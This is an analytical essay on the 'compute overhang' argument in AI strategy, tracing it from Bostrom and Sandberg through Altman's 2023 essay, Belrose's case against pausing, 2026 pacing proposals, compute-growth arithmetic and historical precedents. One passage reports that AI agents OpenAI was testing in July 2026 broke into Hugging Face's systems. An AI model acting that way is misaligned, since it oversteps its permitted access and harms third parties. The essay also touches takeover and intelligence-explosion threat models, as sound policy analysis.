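LessWrong's wiki page on computing overhang cites the chapter but attributes the overhang to inefficient algorithms. Its 2012 text said that large projects used extra computing power to search deeper, as chess programs do, or to run many operations in parallel, as IBM's quiz-playing system Watson did. It suggested that better algorithms could use the same machines far more effectively, and argued that the brain's algorithms are unlikely to be the most efficient, because evolution did not plan them. Muehlhauser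 and Salamon's point about copying, however, holds even if the first AI's algorithms are as efficient as possible.

Early strategists recommended that AI safety research advance faster than AI capability research, so that people would develop safe superhuman AI before any other kind. This advice concerns the order of discoveries and doesn't by itself favor an early or late date for superhuman AI. Pausing capability research while safety research continued would fit the advice, but pausing both would leave the order unchanged and give hardware time to improve.

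### Bostrom on hardware progress

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the fullest early discussion of what an overhang is good and bad for. In chapter 4 he treats the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is effort divided by recalcitrance, so if effort is 100 and recalcitrance is 10, the system improves at a rate of 10. If developers can get further gains by adding spare machines, recalcitrance might fall to 1, and the same effort would produce improvement at a rate of 100. Once the AI is doing much of the research, spare machines also increase the effort, because they can run more copies of it to do research.

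However, the hardware surplus has to last until that point. If more hardware can make up for missing ideas, as Miller assumed in the 2008 debate, developers will already have used the extra machines to improve weaker systems.

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether progress in hardware is desirable. *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 discussion guide for an online reading group, summarizes his answer. Better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, which Bostrom considers probably bad. It also lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they are building, and tends to produce a larger overhang and so a faster intelligence explosion.

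Bostrom sees one advantage in a faster intelligence explosion, which is that it makes a singleton more likely. A singleton is a single power that has no serious rivals and can settle the most important questions for the whole world, and he regards this as better than a world of competing powers. But people would have less opportunity to respond during the transition, and it would be harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. Cheap hardware would also give small projects a better chance of winning, and they are less likely to be careful about safety. That makes a singleton less attractive, because the project that wins is more likely to be a careless one.

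On balance, he considers hardware progress bad from an impersonal perspective, which gives weight to everyone who might ever live. A person-affecting perspective, which counts only people who are already alive, favors speed because advanced technology might save some of them from dying. The guide adds that this preference for speed can change once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending people's lives, because those people then have much more to lose in a catastrophe.

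Bostrom's concern about hardware overhangs leads him to regret fast progress in chips, but not to recommend fast progress in AI software. Slower hardware progress would postpone machine intelligence, which he favors, and reduce the overhang, which he mostly favors. A ban on AI research that left the chip industry alone would also postpone machine intelligence, but it would increase the overhang. His points about hardware don't settle whether such a ban would be worthwhile, so they only weakly support an argument against one.

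Bostrom is less enthusiastic than Sandberg about brain emulation. Emulation research might lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular brain. Sandberg welcomed the possibility that emulation research would bring AI sooner, but Bostrom thinks neuromorphic AI would probably be bad. Emulations might lead to a slower takeoff, perhaps because they would be less efficient and leave less spare hardware, but a slower takeoff also makes competing powers more likely. A second transition, from emulations to AI, might also follow. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the danger of the first transition, but that its effect on the total danger is unclear.

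### Objections from the reading group

The guide also reports two objections from Kenzi Amodei, who agreed that Bostrom was probably right about hardware but questioned some of his reasons.

Amodei first objects to Bostrom's view that remaining in a world without advanced AI carries little risk compared with creating it. She cites the Great Filter, the idea that at least one step between the formation of a star and a civilization that spreads through space must be extremely unlikely. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have found no sign of such a civilization. If the unlikely step is still ahead of humanity, something probably destroys civilizations at about our stage. An AI that took over and spread through space would be as visible as the civilization that built it, so AI is probably not the cause. Other dangers, including unknown ones that arise before AI, would then deserve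 more concern, and a long wait for AI would be riskier than Bostrom supposes.

This would strengthen the case against any delay, with or without an overhang. But it relies on a disputed way of estimating where the filter lies. One commenter on the guide replied that an AI could destroy everyone on Earth without expanding into space. Another thought known risks were far too weak to explain the filter, which suggested that humanity had already passed it.

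Amodei also questioned Bostrom's suggestion that hardware might already be good enough to help people communicate and deliberate. Bostrom acknowledged that better computers had made the internet possible, and with it much of the research on AI risk. Amodei replied that people in the 1800s or the 1960s could have made the same mistake about the machines they had. If past benefits were hard to predict, it is hard to be confident that few remain. Slowing chip development could therefore prevent benefits that nobody can yet name, in addition to having the economic costs that Gwern lists.

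The writers' recommendations differ mainly in which technology they would hold back:

| Writer | Would speed up | Would slow down | Reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | AI software while hardware is scarce; brain emulation | Perhaps Moore's law | Doubts that the software can be hurried or that anyone would slow chips; emulation could also arrive late |
| Goertzel and Pitt | AGI, ethical theory and tools for finding shared values | The early stages of AGI's self-improvement | Expect bans to fail and cannot guarantee a good outcome |
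| Gwern | Nothing | Chip manufacturing, for anyone who wants to delay brain emulation | Does not argue that the policy is desirable |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | AI safety research | AI capability research, relative to safety research | Concerned with the order of discoveries more than the date |
| Bostrom | Brain emulation, in some circumstances | Hardware progress | A larger overhang also makes a singleton more likely, which he counts as a benefit |

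## How the argument was turned against pause proposals

In 2023, the hardware overhang became an argument against pausing AI. By then developers knew that training larger models on more chips worked. The assumed obstacle to AI had changed from a missing idea, in the 2010 version of the argument, to a lack of permission to train larger models.

### The two versions step by step

| Step | 2010 version | 2023 version |
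|---|---|---|
| 1. Something delays AI | Researchers lack an idea | A law or agreement limits training runs |
| 2. Hardware keeps improving | Nobody interferes with chip progress | The pause leaves chips alone, though it may weaken demand for them |
| 3. The delay ends | Somebody makes a breakthrough that few people expected | The pause expires or collapses, or somebody evades it |
| 4. Developers use the compute | They run many copies of the new AI, or fast ones | They train much larger models, then run copies of those |
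| 5. Capability jumps | Human-level AI rapidly improves itself | Models skip levels that developers would otherwise have reached one at a time |
| 6. Conclusion | If AI comes late, expect a sharp transition | Do not pause |

In step 4, opponents of a pause usually mean the training-compute overhang, whereas Shulman and Sandberg were interested in the number of copies, C/R. The training surplus takes longer to use. Copying a finished program is quick, but a lab that regains permission to train has to prepare the data, solve the engineering problems that appear at the new size and wait for the run to finish.

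The newer version is less speculative about what happens when the delay ends. In 2010, nobody could say what the missing idea was. By 2023, labs had been scaling up their training runs for years, so it was easy to guess that they would resume doing so once a cap on training ended.

### Altman's preference for an early start

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay on OpenAI's plans for developing AGI, chief executive Sam Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many at OpenAI considered "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" the safest combination, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. Shorter timelines seemed to make coordination easier and to make a slower takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang." A slower takeoff would give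 people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

Altman wrote this a month before the open letter that called for a pause, so he was not answering it. The plan in his essay was to move quickly at first and keep the option of slowing down later. OpenAI suggested in the essay that the most advanced projects might one day agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. It also expected that coordination to slow down "at critical junctures" would be important.

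The argument for an early start works only if nobody can choose the speed of takeoff directly and starting early makes a slow takeoff more likely. Otherwise, a slow takeoff after a long wait would seem better than one after a short wait, because people would get the same amount of time during the takeoff and more time before it. Time during the takeoff must also be worth more than time before it, which is plausible for some kinds of work. Safety researchers would have powerful systems to study, and governments, which often regulate in response to events, would have something to respond to.

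Suppose that hurrying brings AGI in five years and leads to a three-year takeoff, while holding back brings it in eight years and leads to a one-year takeoff. Hurrying means three fewer years to prepare before AGI and two more years with powerful AI during takeoff. It is the better choice if a year during takeoff is worth more than a year and a half beforehand. Someone who expects holding back to shorten the takeoff by only a few months would reach the opposite conclusion from the same reasoning.

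Altman did not explain why short timelines would mean a smaller overhang, and readers disagreed about what he meant. One commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* thought he had it backwards, because labs in 2023 could still greatly increase their compute, so AGI that arrived very soon would have plenty of room to scale up. Another commenter took him to mean that if people put off working on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that it might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

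The first commenter accepted that this made sense, but pointed out that a ten-year timeline could mean either that researchers work for ten years and then succeed, or that they stop for ten years and then build AGI almost immediately. Suppose that in 2033 labs can afford a training run of 10^29 operations. If researchers have worked the whole time and AGI turns out to need 10^29, there is no training-compute overhang. If they stopped in 2023, when they were close to a design that needed 10^26, they can afford a thousand times the compute that design requires.

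A long timeline therefore creates this kind of surplus only if something holds developers back for part of that time. Altman's reasoning is stronger as an objection to a pause than as a general reason to want AGI soon.

Some commenters also doubted that the reasoning had guided OpenAI's decisions. One suspected that Altman was justifying what he already wanted to do, and argued that releasing ChatGPT had intensified competition between labs. If so, the release made coordination harder, which weakens Altman's other reason for favoring short timelines. Another pointed out that OpenAI said it had postponed GPT-4's release to avoid speeding up the field, which is hard to reconcile with wanting AGI sooner.

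### The open letter and Belrose's reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Six months is too short for much spare hardware to build up. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it rises by about 15 percent in six months.

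Some critics expected the pause to last much longer. If labs had to prove their systems safe before resuming, they might need decades, and the jump in capabilities when the pause ended would grow with every year of waiting.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the overhang claim in detail in *AI pause will likely backfire* (September 2023), as part of a broader case that a pause would also hurt safety research and push AI development underground or abroad. The essay distinguishes the pause that supporters would design from the one governments would probably adopt. Belrose expected a real pause to leave out hardware research, because graphics chips have many uses besides AI and restricting them would be politically harder. Most pause proposals, including the open letter, covered only software.

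Belrose then extrapolated from the performance per dollar of graphics chips, which doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that trend continued, better hardware alone would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If the pause ended all at once, developers could immediately use these gains to train more powerful models more cheaply. Belrose predicted a "rapid and fairly discontinuous" rise in capability, which could lead to a fast takeoff.

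A government could instead lift the limit gradually. Belrose thought this would help but not fully solve the problem, since the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. By Belrose's figures, hardware improves 16-fold during a ten-year pause. If the government then takes five years to lift the limit, hardware doubles twice more in that time, so the limit has to rise 64-fold to catch up, doubling every ten months instead of every 30. If the government takes 20 years, the limit doubles every 20 months. A slow enough schedule brings the pace close to normal, but Belrose doubted that politicians would follow one.

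Even if developers' computing power jumps suddenly after a pause, they will have no more of it than they would have had on the same date without one. The danger is that they reach that level quickly, with little experience of the levels in between.

Several of Belrose's other claims make the jump look smaller. Belrose says that existing models would keep getting more powerful during a pause on software, because better chips make it cheaper for a model to generate many ideas, compare them and check its own work. Belrose counts this as a problem for the pause, but it also means that people would see part of the benefit of new hardware during the pause instead of all of it at the end.

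The essay also assumes that countries outside the pause would keep improving their AI, though somewhat more slowly. When the pause ended, labs in the countries that had paused would then partly be catching up with systems that already existed elsewhere. Their progress could still be fast and could still upset the balance between countries, but much of it would not be new to the world. The more AI development the pause had driven abroad, the smaller the new part would be.

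Belrose's reason for expecting a slow takeoff without a pause raises a similar difficulty. A neural network's performance improves as a power law in the compute used to train it, so each further gain takes much more compute than the last. If, for illustration, a model's error rate were proportional to C^-0.05, where C is training compute, sixteen times more compute would cut errors by about 13 percent. A small drop in errors can make a large practical difference, so this does not show that the jump would be harmless. But if diminishing returns keep progress gradual without a pause, they should also reduce the effect of a sudden increase in compute.

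Belrose concluded that unless governments carried out a pause perfectly, the overhang would probably add more catastrophic risk than the extra safety research removed. The essay gives numbers for hardware growth but none for the risk added or removed.

### Harmful, or less helpful than it seems

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023 and published in 2024, separates four objections that are easy to confuse. Two are that campaigning for a pause might produce bad publicity and that it might take effort away from something more useful. The other two are about the pause itself. One is that a pause does harm on balance because of the overhang, and the other is only that it does less good than a simple estimate implies.

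Suppose labs stop large training runs for two years and then, thanks to better chips and methods, make up nine months of the lost time. The pause has delayed dangerous AI by 15 months instead of 24. This supports the weaker objection, but someone can accept that objection and still favor the pause. To show that the pause was harmful overall, an opponent must also show that the harm from the rapid catch-up outweighs the benefit of 15 months of delay.

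The post says this stronger objection usually rests on two claims. The first is that most progress on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) will come from studying models that are close to superhuman. The second is that labs will catch up so quickly after a pause that, by the time AI reaches a given level, researchers will have made less progress on alignment than they would have without the pause. The post leaves the first claim aside and disputes the second.

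The argument compares capability that rises steadily from 0 to 10 points over ten periods with capability that a pause holds at 0 for nine periods and that then rises by 10 in the last one. Steady progress seems safer because people get to work with the intermediate systems. This comparison assumes that danger begins at 10 points rather than at 7 or 2, that capability rises by the full 10 points after the pause, and that what people learn from harmless systems still applies to dangerous ones.

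The author mainly doubts that AI development would fully catch up after a pause. A pause would reduce investment in chips, research and the tools for running large training jobs, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the work missed during the pause also has to be done in a fixed order. The author takes the 2023 chip shortage as strong evidence that hardware would still limit developers.

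This reasoning applies better to a broad halt to AI research than to a cap on the largest training runs. Under a cap, companies would still earn money from existing models, which would give them reason to buy chips and look for cheaper methods. The post acknowledges that a sharp rise is more plausible if a pause slows only one input while everything else continues as before.

The point about timing applies to any kind of pause. People who expect most useful alignment work to happen near the end often expect that period to last only a couple of years. If it would have lasted two years without a pause, and labs take two years to catch up after a pause, researchers lose no time with advanced models. They lose a lot of time only if labs catch up within months, or a year at most. The author thinks that is unlikely but doesn't estimate how long catching up would take.

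The author also argues that people should start out skeptical of claims that a policy's side effect outweighs its main effect. This is a reasonable starting point, but it can't settle the question, and the author acknowledges that such claims are sometimes true. The author also points out that the case for a five-year pause is weaker if superintelligence is unlikely to arrive within the next five years anyway, because the pause would have less to prevent.

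Someone can expect some overhang and still want a pause. *We're not ready*, a forum post about pausing and responsible scaling, considers a US moratorium on training runs larger than any so far, lasting until there is a convincing scientific way to limit the risks. Its author would probably welcome the moratorium even if it did not slow hardware production or improvements in algorithms.

### Altman's chip plans

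In early 2024, news reports said that Altman was trying to raise perhaps as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's production of AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argued that these plans conflicted with OpenAI's stated strategy. If Altman wanted AGI early because there would be less spare computing power, he had a reason not to make computing power more plentiful. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Altman's 2023 essay drew the same conclusion, and took the fundraising as evidence that the overhang argument had been a rationalization.

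Defenders replied that a gradual increase in chips is much less dangerous than a sudden one. They expected no sharp break when AGI arrives, because slightly weaker systems would already be doing a great deal of valuable work. New chips would go straight to running and training those systems, and developers would learn from each increase in scale. They saw the dangerous case as a sudden discovery after long neglect of AI, much as in the 2010 version. Some defenders added that AI chips are built for the kinds of models now in use, so a very different and more capable AI might not run well on them.

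Critics found this unconvincing. Chip factories make whatever sells, so new ones would also increase the supply of more flexible chips, either directly or by freeing older factories to make them. The critics also argued that Altman's plan would mean more computing power by the time AGI arrived than if OpenAI were just as successful but he left chip production alone. One defender conceded that the plan would make the takeoff faster, though not necessarily fast enough to be dangerous.

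The dispute also exposed a problem with using the overhang as a general reason to hurry. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, the next day might bring very powerful AI and an extremely fast takeoff, so speeding everything up would not slow the takeoff. If everybody slept for 20 years while chips and algorithms stayed the same, the delay would not make the takeoff faster. Hurrying slows a takeoff only if something important stays scarce. For people who expect AGI to come from scaling up existing methods, that is mainly chips, whose supply Altman proposed to increase.

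Whether Altman's two positions conflict depends partly on which overhang he had in mind. If labs use every new chip for larger training runs as soon as they can, more chips don't necessarily create a training-compute overhang. But more chips do raise C, so developers can run more copies once AGI exists, unless the AGI is proportionally larger. Altman's essay was about takeoff, and this second effect matters most for takeoff speed.

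Critics have continued to make this charge. In a later comment on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, its author said the post had "aged quite well," citing up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals that OpenAI had secured in 2025. *If Anyone Builds It* calls the overhang argument Altman's excuse for rushing ahead in 2023 and says his hardware expansion showed it to be hollow. The expansion is evidence about how seriously Altman took the argument, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is correct.

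But his spending suggests one practical difficulty. Successful AI products attract money for more chips, data centers and power plants, so racing ahead to use up spare hardware can increase the supply, while a pause might reduce it.

### The 2026 debate over pacing

People still used the argument at the start of 2026, but usually as one of many against a pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. One is that an overhang of compute or algorithms builds up and the world gets no chance to learn from weaker systems. In a more extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous AI on consumer hardware, and governments lose any practical way to control it. Bostrom calls the list as a whole plausible but doesn't estimate how likely this outcome is.

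Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully. This resembles Altman's 2023 plan, but Bostrom would ideally place the pause after a working system exists and before developers scale it up as far as they can. Developers would then be leaving computing power unused when they could do the most with it, so the plan only works if they keep control over when and how fast to use it.

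In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told interviewers the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities.

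Altman's 2023 essay had allowed for slowing down at critical points, so this isn't a simple reversal. But the earlier argument implies that a slowdown becomes riskier if chips accumulate during it. In the remarks Axios quotes, Altman argues for giving society more time and doesn't mention that risk.

A brief pause at one company would create little overhang, because little new hardware arrives in a few weeks and competitors keep advancing the field in the meantime. A long, industry-wide pause would be closer to the case Belrose described.

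The same month, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate pause.

The overhang does not seem to have been a leading objection. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) gives the main criticisms as regulatory capture (companies shaping rules for their own benefit), virtue signaling, naivety about China, and the oddity of an industry asking the government to stop work it could stop itself. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a long survey of the dispute from August 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz names three basic objections to a full pause: coordination is too hard, the benefits of AI are too great to give up,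 or AI will not become powerful enough to need a pause. Neither list includes the overhang. Others may have raised it, but these two summaries suggest that it mattered less than competition with China and distrust of the companies.

The letter's modest request may be part of the reason. Some signatories wanted progress to be faster than it already was, but without accelerating uncontrollably. A plan that lets labs keep using new chips at a limited rate leaves less idle capacity than one that stops labs from using them at all.

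The policy writer Samuel Hammond, a supporter of pacing whom Mowshowitz quotes, used spare hardware to argue for a slowdown. He observed that recent advances came mostly from further training on older computing clusters, while companies were about to bring far more computing power into use. He gave this as one reason to expect explosive progress once AI systems could do all the work of AI research, and so as a reason to prepare ways of delaying each step. An opponent of pausing could take the same hardware as a warning about what would happen when the delay ended. The two sides disagree about whether anyone could control the pace as the new computing power came into use.

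Some people who favor a slowdown also plan for the overhang. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, warns that an international agreement could leave unused compute behind if it dissolved. This worry led the group to propose "mutually assured compute destruction" in its *AI 2040* scenario. The group considers such a measure less important for US-only rules, because they would not last as long. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

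One of its proposals for the United States would make companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for making AI more capable. All the compute would be in use, but a company could still have a large overhang when the rule ended. If it raised the share for capability research from 5 to 50 percent, it would have ten times as much compute for that work without buying more chips. But it would have to take most of the extra compute from paying customers, and it might not want to.

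A stricter version would require companies to use their compute only for outside customers and leave the rest idle, which amounts to a pause. AI Futures Project sees two main gaps in it. Companies might prepare large amounts of training data before the rule took effect, and human researchers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Either would help companies advance quickly afterwards, even without new chips.

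The group also faces the choice Altman described in 2023, between time before a takeoff and time during it. It is confident that governments should pace development aggressively once AI can fully automate software engineering. Starting sooner would add more time before that point but lengthen the takeoff by less. Whether this is a good trade depends on which stage is most dangerous. Some members think aggressive pacing would clearly be good now, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good.

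## How much computing power builds up during a pause

The surplus at the end of a pause depends on how fast hardware improves and how long developers have to wait. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every T years, a delay of D years multiplies the hardware overhang by

2^(D/T).

With T = 2, a ten-year pause gives a factor of 2^5 = 32, and a twenty-year pause gives 2^10 = 1,024. The formula assumes that developers' budgets don't change and that each copy of the AI needs as much compute as before.

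The estimate depends heavily on the doubling time, T. Belrose used 2.5 years, based on the performance per dollar of graphics chips. Gan instead tracks all the compute in use and assumes that it doubles every six months. Over five years, Belrose's figure gives a factor of 4 and Gan's gives 1,024. Both doubling times can be right, because a lab's total compute grows with its spending as well as with performance per dollar. But a pause could change how much labs spend, and Gan's model doesn't account for that.

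The *AI 2040* deal would let compute grow while barring companies from using algorithms judged too dangerous. Forethought estimates that an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it lasted until 2040. Under the AI Futures Project's estimate of how compute speeds up an explosion, a 600-fold speedup corresponds to roughly 10,000 times as much compute. By 2040, more companies and countries would also have enough compute to start their own explosion.

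### What a cap on training runs leaves growing

The compute in a training run is the product of three quantities:

money spent on the cluster × operations per second per dollar × length of the run.

According to research Gan cites, training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or quadrupled each year. At Belrose's rate, better chips contribute a factor of 1.32 a year, which leaves a factor of about 3 for higher spending and longer training runs. If runs became 20 percent longer each year, to take an illustrative figure, spending would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year to make up the rest. A three-month run would then grow to seven and a half months after five years. If run length grew much faster, runs would soon last several years, so spending is probably the largest of the three factors.

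Chips can keep improving while the size of training runs is capped. Run length doesn't build up the way chip improvements do, because a lab that makes up for lost time with a longer run also has to wait longer for the result. Companies might keep spending on chips to serve customers, or they might cut back.

The table compares the largest training run a lab could afford when a cap ended with the largest run before it began. Only the last row includes any increase in run length. The figures in brackets give each increase in size as months of growth at the usual rate.

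| Spending on clusters | After a two-year cap | After a five-year cap |
|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 1.7 times (5 months) | 4 times (12 months) |
| Doubles half as often as before | 4.4 times (13 months) | 40 times (32 months) |
| Grows as before | 11 times (21 months) | 410 times (52 months) |
| No cap | 16 times (24 months) | 1,024 times (60 months) |

When the cap ends after five years, labs can recover one year of lost growth if spending has stayed flat, and more than four if it has grown as before. The overhang therefore depends much more on spending than on progress in chip design. The table also shows only how much compute labs could afford. A lab that trains a model with 40 times more compute might get less out of that compute than if it had scaled up gradually.

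Researchers can keep improving algorithms under a cap on training computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. It reports that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, five years under a fixed cap would improve the best model labs could train by as much as raising the cap 243-fold.

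Before the cap, compute grew fourfold a year and algorithms improved threefold, which together multiplied progress by 12. Under the cap, only the threefold improvement remains. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 44 percent of the earlier pace, so a cap alone slows progress without stopping it. Labs would use most of the better algorithms as they found them, and people would become familiar with the resulting models while the cap was in force.

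AI Impacts notes, though, that some algorithms only become possible, or the best choice, at larger scales, so those improvements would have to wait. It also doubts that labs would make up for a cap by working harder on algorithms, because their staff can't easily switch from building larger systems to inventing better methods, and a lab that could have made faster progress on algorithms would probably have done so already.

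### Would companies keep buying chips?

The main reason to expect computing power to keep growing during a pause is demand from customers who already use AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes strict but adjustable limits on AI computation and still expects training and running smaller models to require "huge amounts of specialized components." He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks the language models of the time could support 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth even if nobody built larger ones. The chip shortage that Second Thoughts described in 2026 also suggests that customers want more computing than companies can supply.

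Some rules might even encourage companies to buy more chips. Gan points out that if a rule limits the share of compute a lab may spend on making AI more capable, the lab could buy more hardware to restore its old speed. If a lab used 50 percent of its chips for this work and a rule then limited it to 5 percent, it could do as much as before by owning ten times as many chips. A cap on the size of each run gives labs no such incentive.

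Jeffrey Heninger argued in December 2023 that a pause would slow hardware progress. AI is one of the major markets for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialized AI chips, so he expected less AI development to mean less progress in both. His AI Impacts post, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, also emphasizes that new technologies often depend on investors who expect future profits. Even a temporary ban would give those investors reason to think that AI may not be the next big thing. Venture capital could leave quickly and might return quickly, but researchers who had changed careers and students who had chosen other fields would be harder to win back.

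Aguirre and Heninger disagree partly because they are considering different kinds of pause. Heninger's example is a worldwide ban on all progress in AI capabilities for five years. Under Aguirre's limits, companies could still sell existing models and develop new ones below the cap. Chip spending would probably fall less under this cap than under a full ban, although investors would presumably stop funding the part that is a bet on much larger models.

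Investors can also withdraw without government action. Li (2026) writes in a US Federal Reserve article that many earlier technologies with economy-wide effects, including 19th-century canals and railroads, brought heavy overinvestment. If the same is true of AI, a pause that ended a boom would stop companies from adding chips, but it could leave them with data centers that no longer had customers. The total stock of chips would grow less during the pause, but more of it would be idle and available when the pause ended.

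New chips also need buildings and electricity before anyone can use them. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives a construction time of 15 months for a new supercomputer. Chips stored in warehouses would therefore cause no immediate jump in available computing power, and a shortage of electricity could delay their use further. A pause of several years would weaken this constraint if utilities and builders used the time to catch up.

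How much aging chips reduce total compute depends on whether companies are adding new ones. If a fifth of chips leave service each year and nobody replaces them, about a third remain after five years. But if total compute doubles every six months, fifteen sixteenths of the compute in use after two years will have arrived during those two years, so losing the old chips barely reduces the total. Old chips may also stay useful for a long time, since Second Thoughts found that rents for four-year-old chips were rising.

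If a cap lets companies keep selling AI, the middle row of the table seems a reasonable guess, and the third row is possible if customer demand stays as strong as in 2026. Under a broad ban with no clear end, investment is more likely to stay flat or fall. These are judgments about how investors would behave, because nobody has observed either kind of pause.

### Could labs catch up?

The two conditions in *Cruxes for overhang* are that the escape from the cap is sudden and that it is possible to largely catch up afterwards, and either could fail.

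A cap might end suddenly because the law expires without being extended, or because developers eventually meet a condition the law sets for ending it. Labs might also evade the cap. AI Impacts points out that inspectors can find training runs above 10^26 operations much more easily than runs above 10^20, and that monitoring any fixed threshold gets harder as the world's total compute grows. It suggests checking how often similar rules have ended suddenly or failed through evasion, but doesn't do this itself.

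An overhang can help end an agreement to pause AI development. In Gan's model of a pause between two rival countries, each will pay no more for inspections than it gains from cooperating. As compute accumulates, a country that cheated could catch up faster, so its rival would have less time to react and would need more thorough inspections. Under Gan's assumed payoffs, the agreement is workable for 18.9 months. It lasts 25.5 months if both countries also do verified safety research, and 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much. These figures depend on compute doubling every six months, so the agreement could last longer if chip investment fell during the pause.

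To see what catching up would require, AI Impacts asks how good GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model that size in 2018. If it would have been almost as good, compute was the main thing missing, and a lab allowed to train a much larger model can make up most of the lost time. If it would have been far worse, the methods and experience labs gained in between mattered a lot.

How easily labs can catch up after a pause also determines how much of its lead a lab loses by pausing alone. If catching up is easy, a leader that stops for a year loses less than a year of its lead. Someone who argues that a pause would make the leading lab lose its lead, and also that it would create a dangerous overhang, is assuming that catching up is hard in the first case and easy in the second.

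A pause would also interrupt the ways that AI progress leads to further progress. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for larger models. It also attracts investors and researchers, helps with the research, and produces useful data when people talk to chatbots. Frightening capabilities can slow progress by turning the public or governments against further development. AI Impacts judges that, overall, these effects speed up progress, which makes a complete catch-up after a pause less likely. Labs would lose less under a cap than under a ban, because they would keep their customers and much of their revenue.

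The effect of a pause also depends on what labs have to stop doing. If they can't release new models but can still train them, they can keep learning how to build larger systems. They would then have little catching up to do when the pause ended, although the public might still face a large jump in capabilities when labs released several years of work at once.

### The search for precedents

Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies. He wanted cases where a technology depended heavily on some input, as AI depends on chips, and an outside event such as a war or a law stopped the technology's progress while the input kept improving. If overhangs are common, progress after such a pause should be unusually fast until the technology returns to its old trend.

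Heninger used two collections of data. AI Impacts' investigation of sudden technological progress contains 21 case studies. The Performance Curve Database, from the Santa Fe Institute, has 135 entries, most of which track a product's average cost and the quantity produced. He examined several hundred graphs for a steady trend followed by a pause and then a rapid recovery, and where he found this pattern, he looked for the cause. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later made legal again.

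The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because the Second World War diverted industry to more important work. Engineers developed jet engines during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before another pause. Heninger adds that few people had much reason to spend money on the record. With more at stake, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car earlier, and progress would have been smoother.

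Progress in fiber-optic cables paused without anyone stopping the work, then returned completely to the trend, so its graph looks even more like an overhang. Most new generations of cable required one major design change, but the fourth required three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and moved to the next. Heninger set these cases aside because the technology itself caused the delays. They are closer to the 2010 version of the argument, in which researchers lack an idea, although the later gains came more from new designs than from accumulated inputs.

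The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and completely reversed the ban in 1933. Manufacturing improved during Prohibition, and other countries continued to produce alcohol, so American producers might have returned with much lower costs. Heninger found no reliable cost data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that costs fell suddenly.

He concluded that he knew of no good example of an overhang. Many of the graphs had no clear trend, and many showed a pause followed by growth at a similar or slower rate. He also pointed out that people don't expect an overhang in nuclear power. Nuclear supporters think that lighter regulation could make plants about ten times cheaper to build, returning costs to their 1960s level. If costs had continued to fall at the rate of the early 1960s, plants would now be about a million times cheaper.

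Apart from lost investment and weaker demand for inputs, Heninger's main explanation is that governments rarely lift restrictions completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar the next year, strict guidelines replaced the halt, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. Heninger also cites research on policies that narrowly won state referendums. About 40 percent of them were still in force a century later, which is considerable persistence, although most had ended.

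The most detailed counterexample came from a reader in the LessWrong discussion *are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. Between the world wars, the major powers agreed to limit their navies. Aircraft kept improving during that time, and after the limits ended the United States built many aircraft carriers. Counting each small escort carrier as 30 percent of a full-sized one, the reader calculated that the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War.

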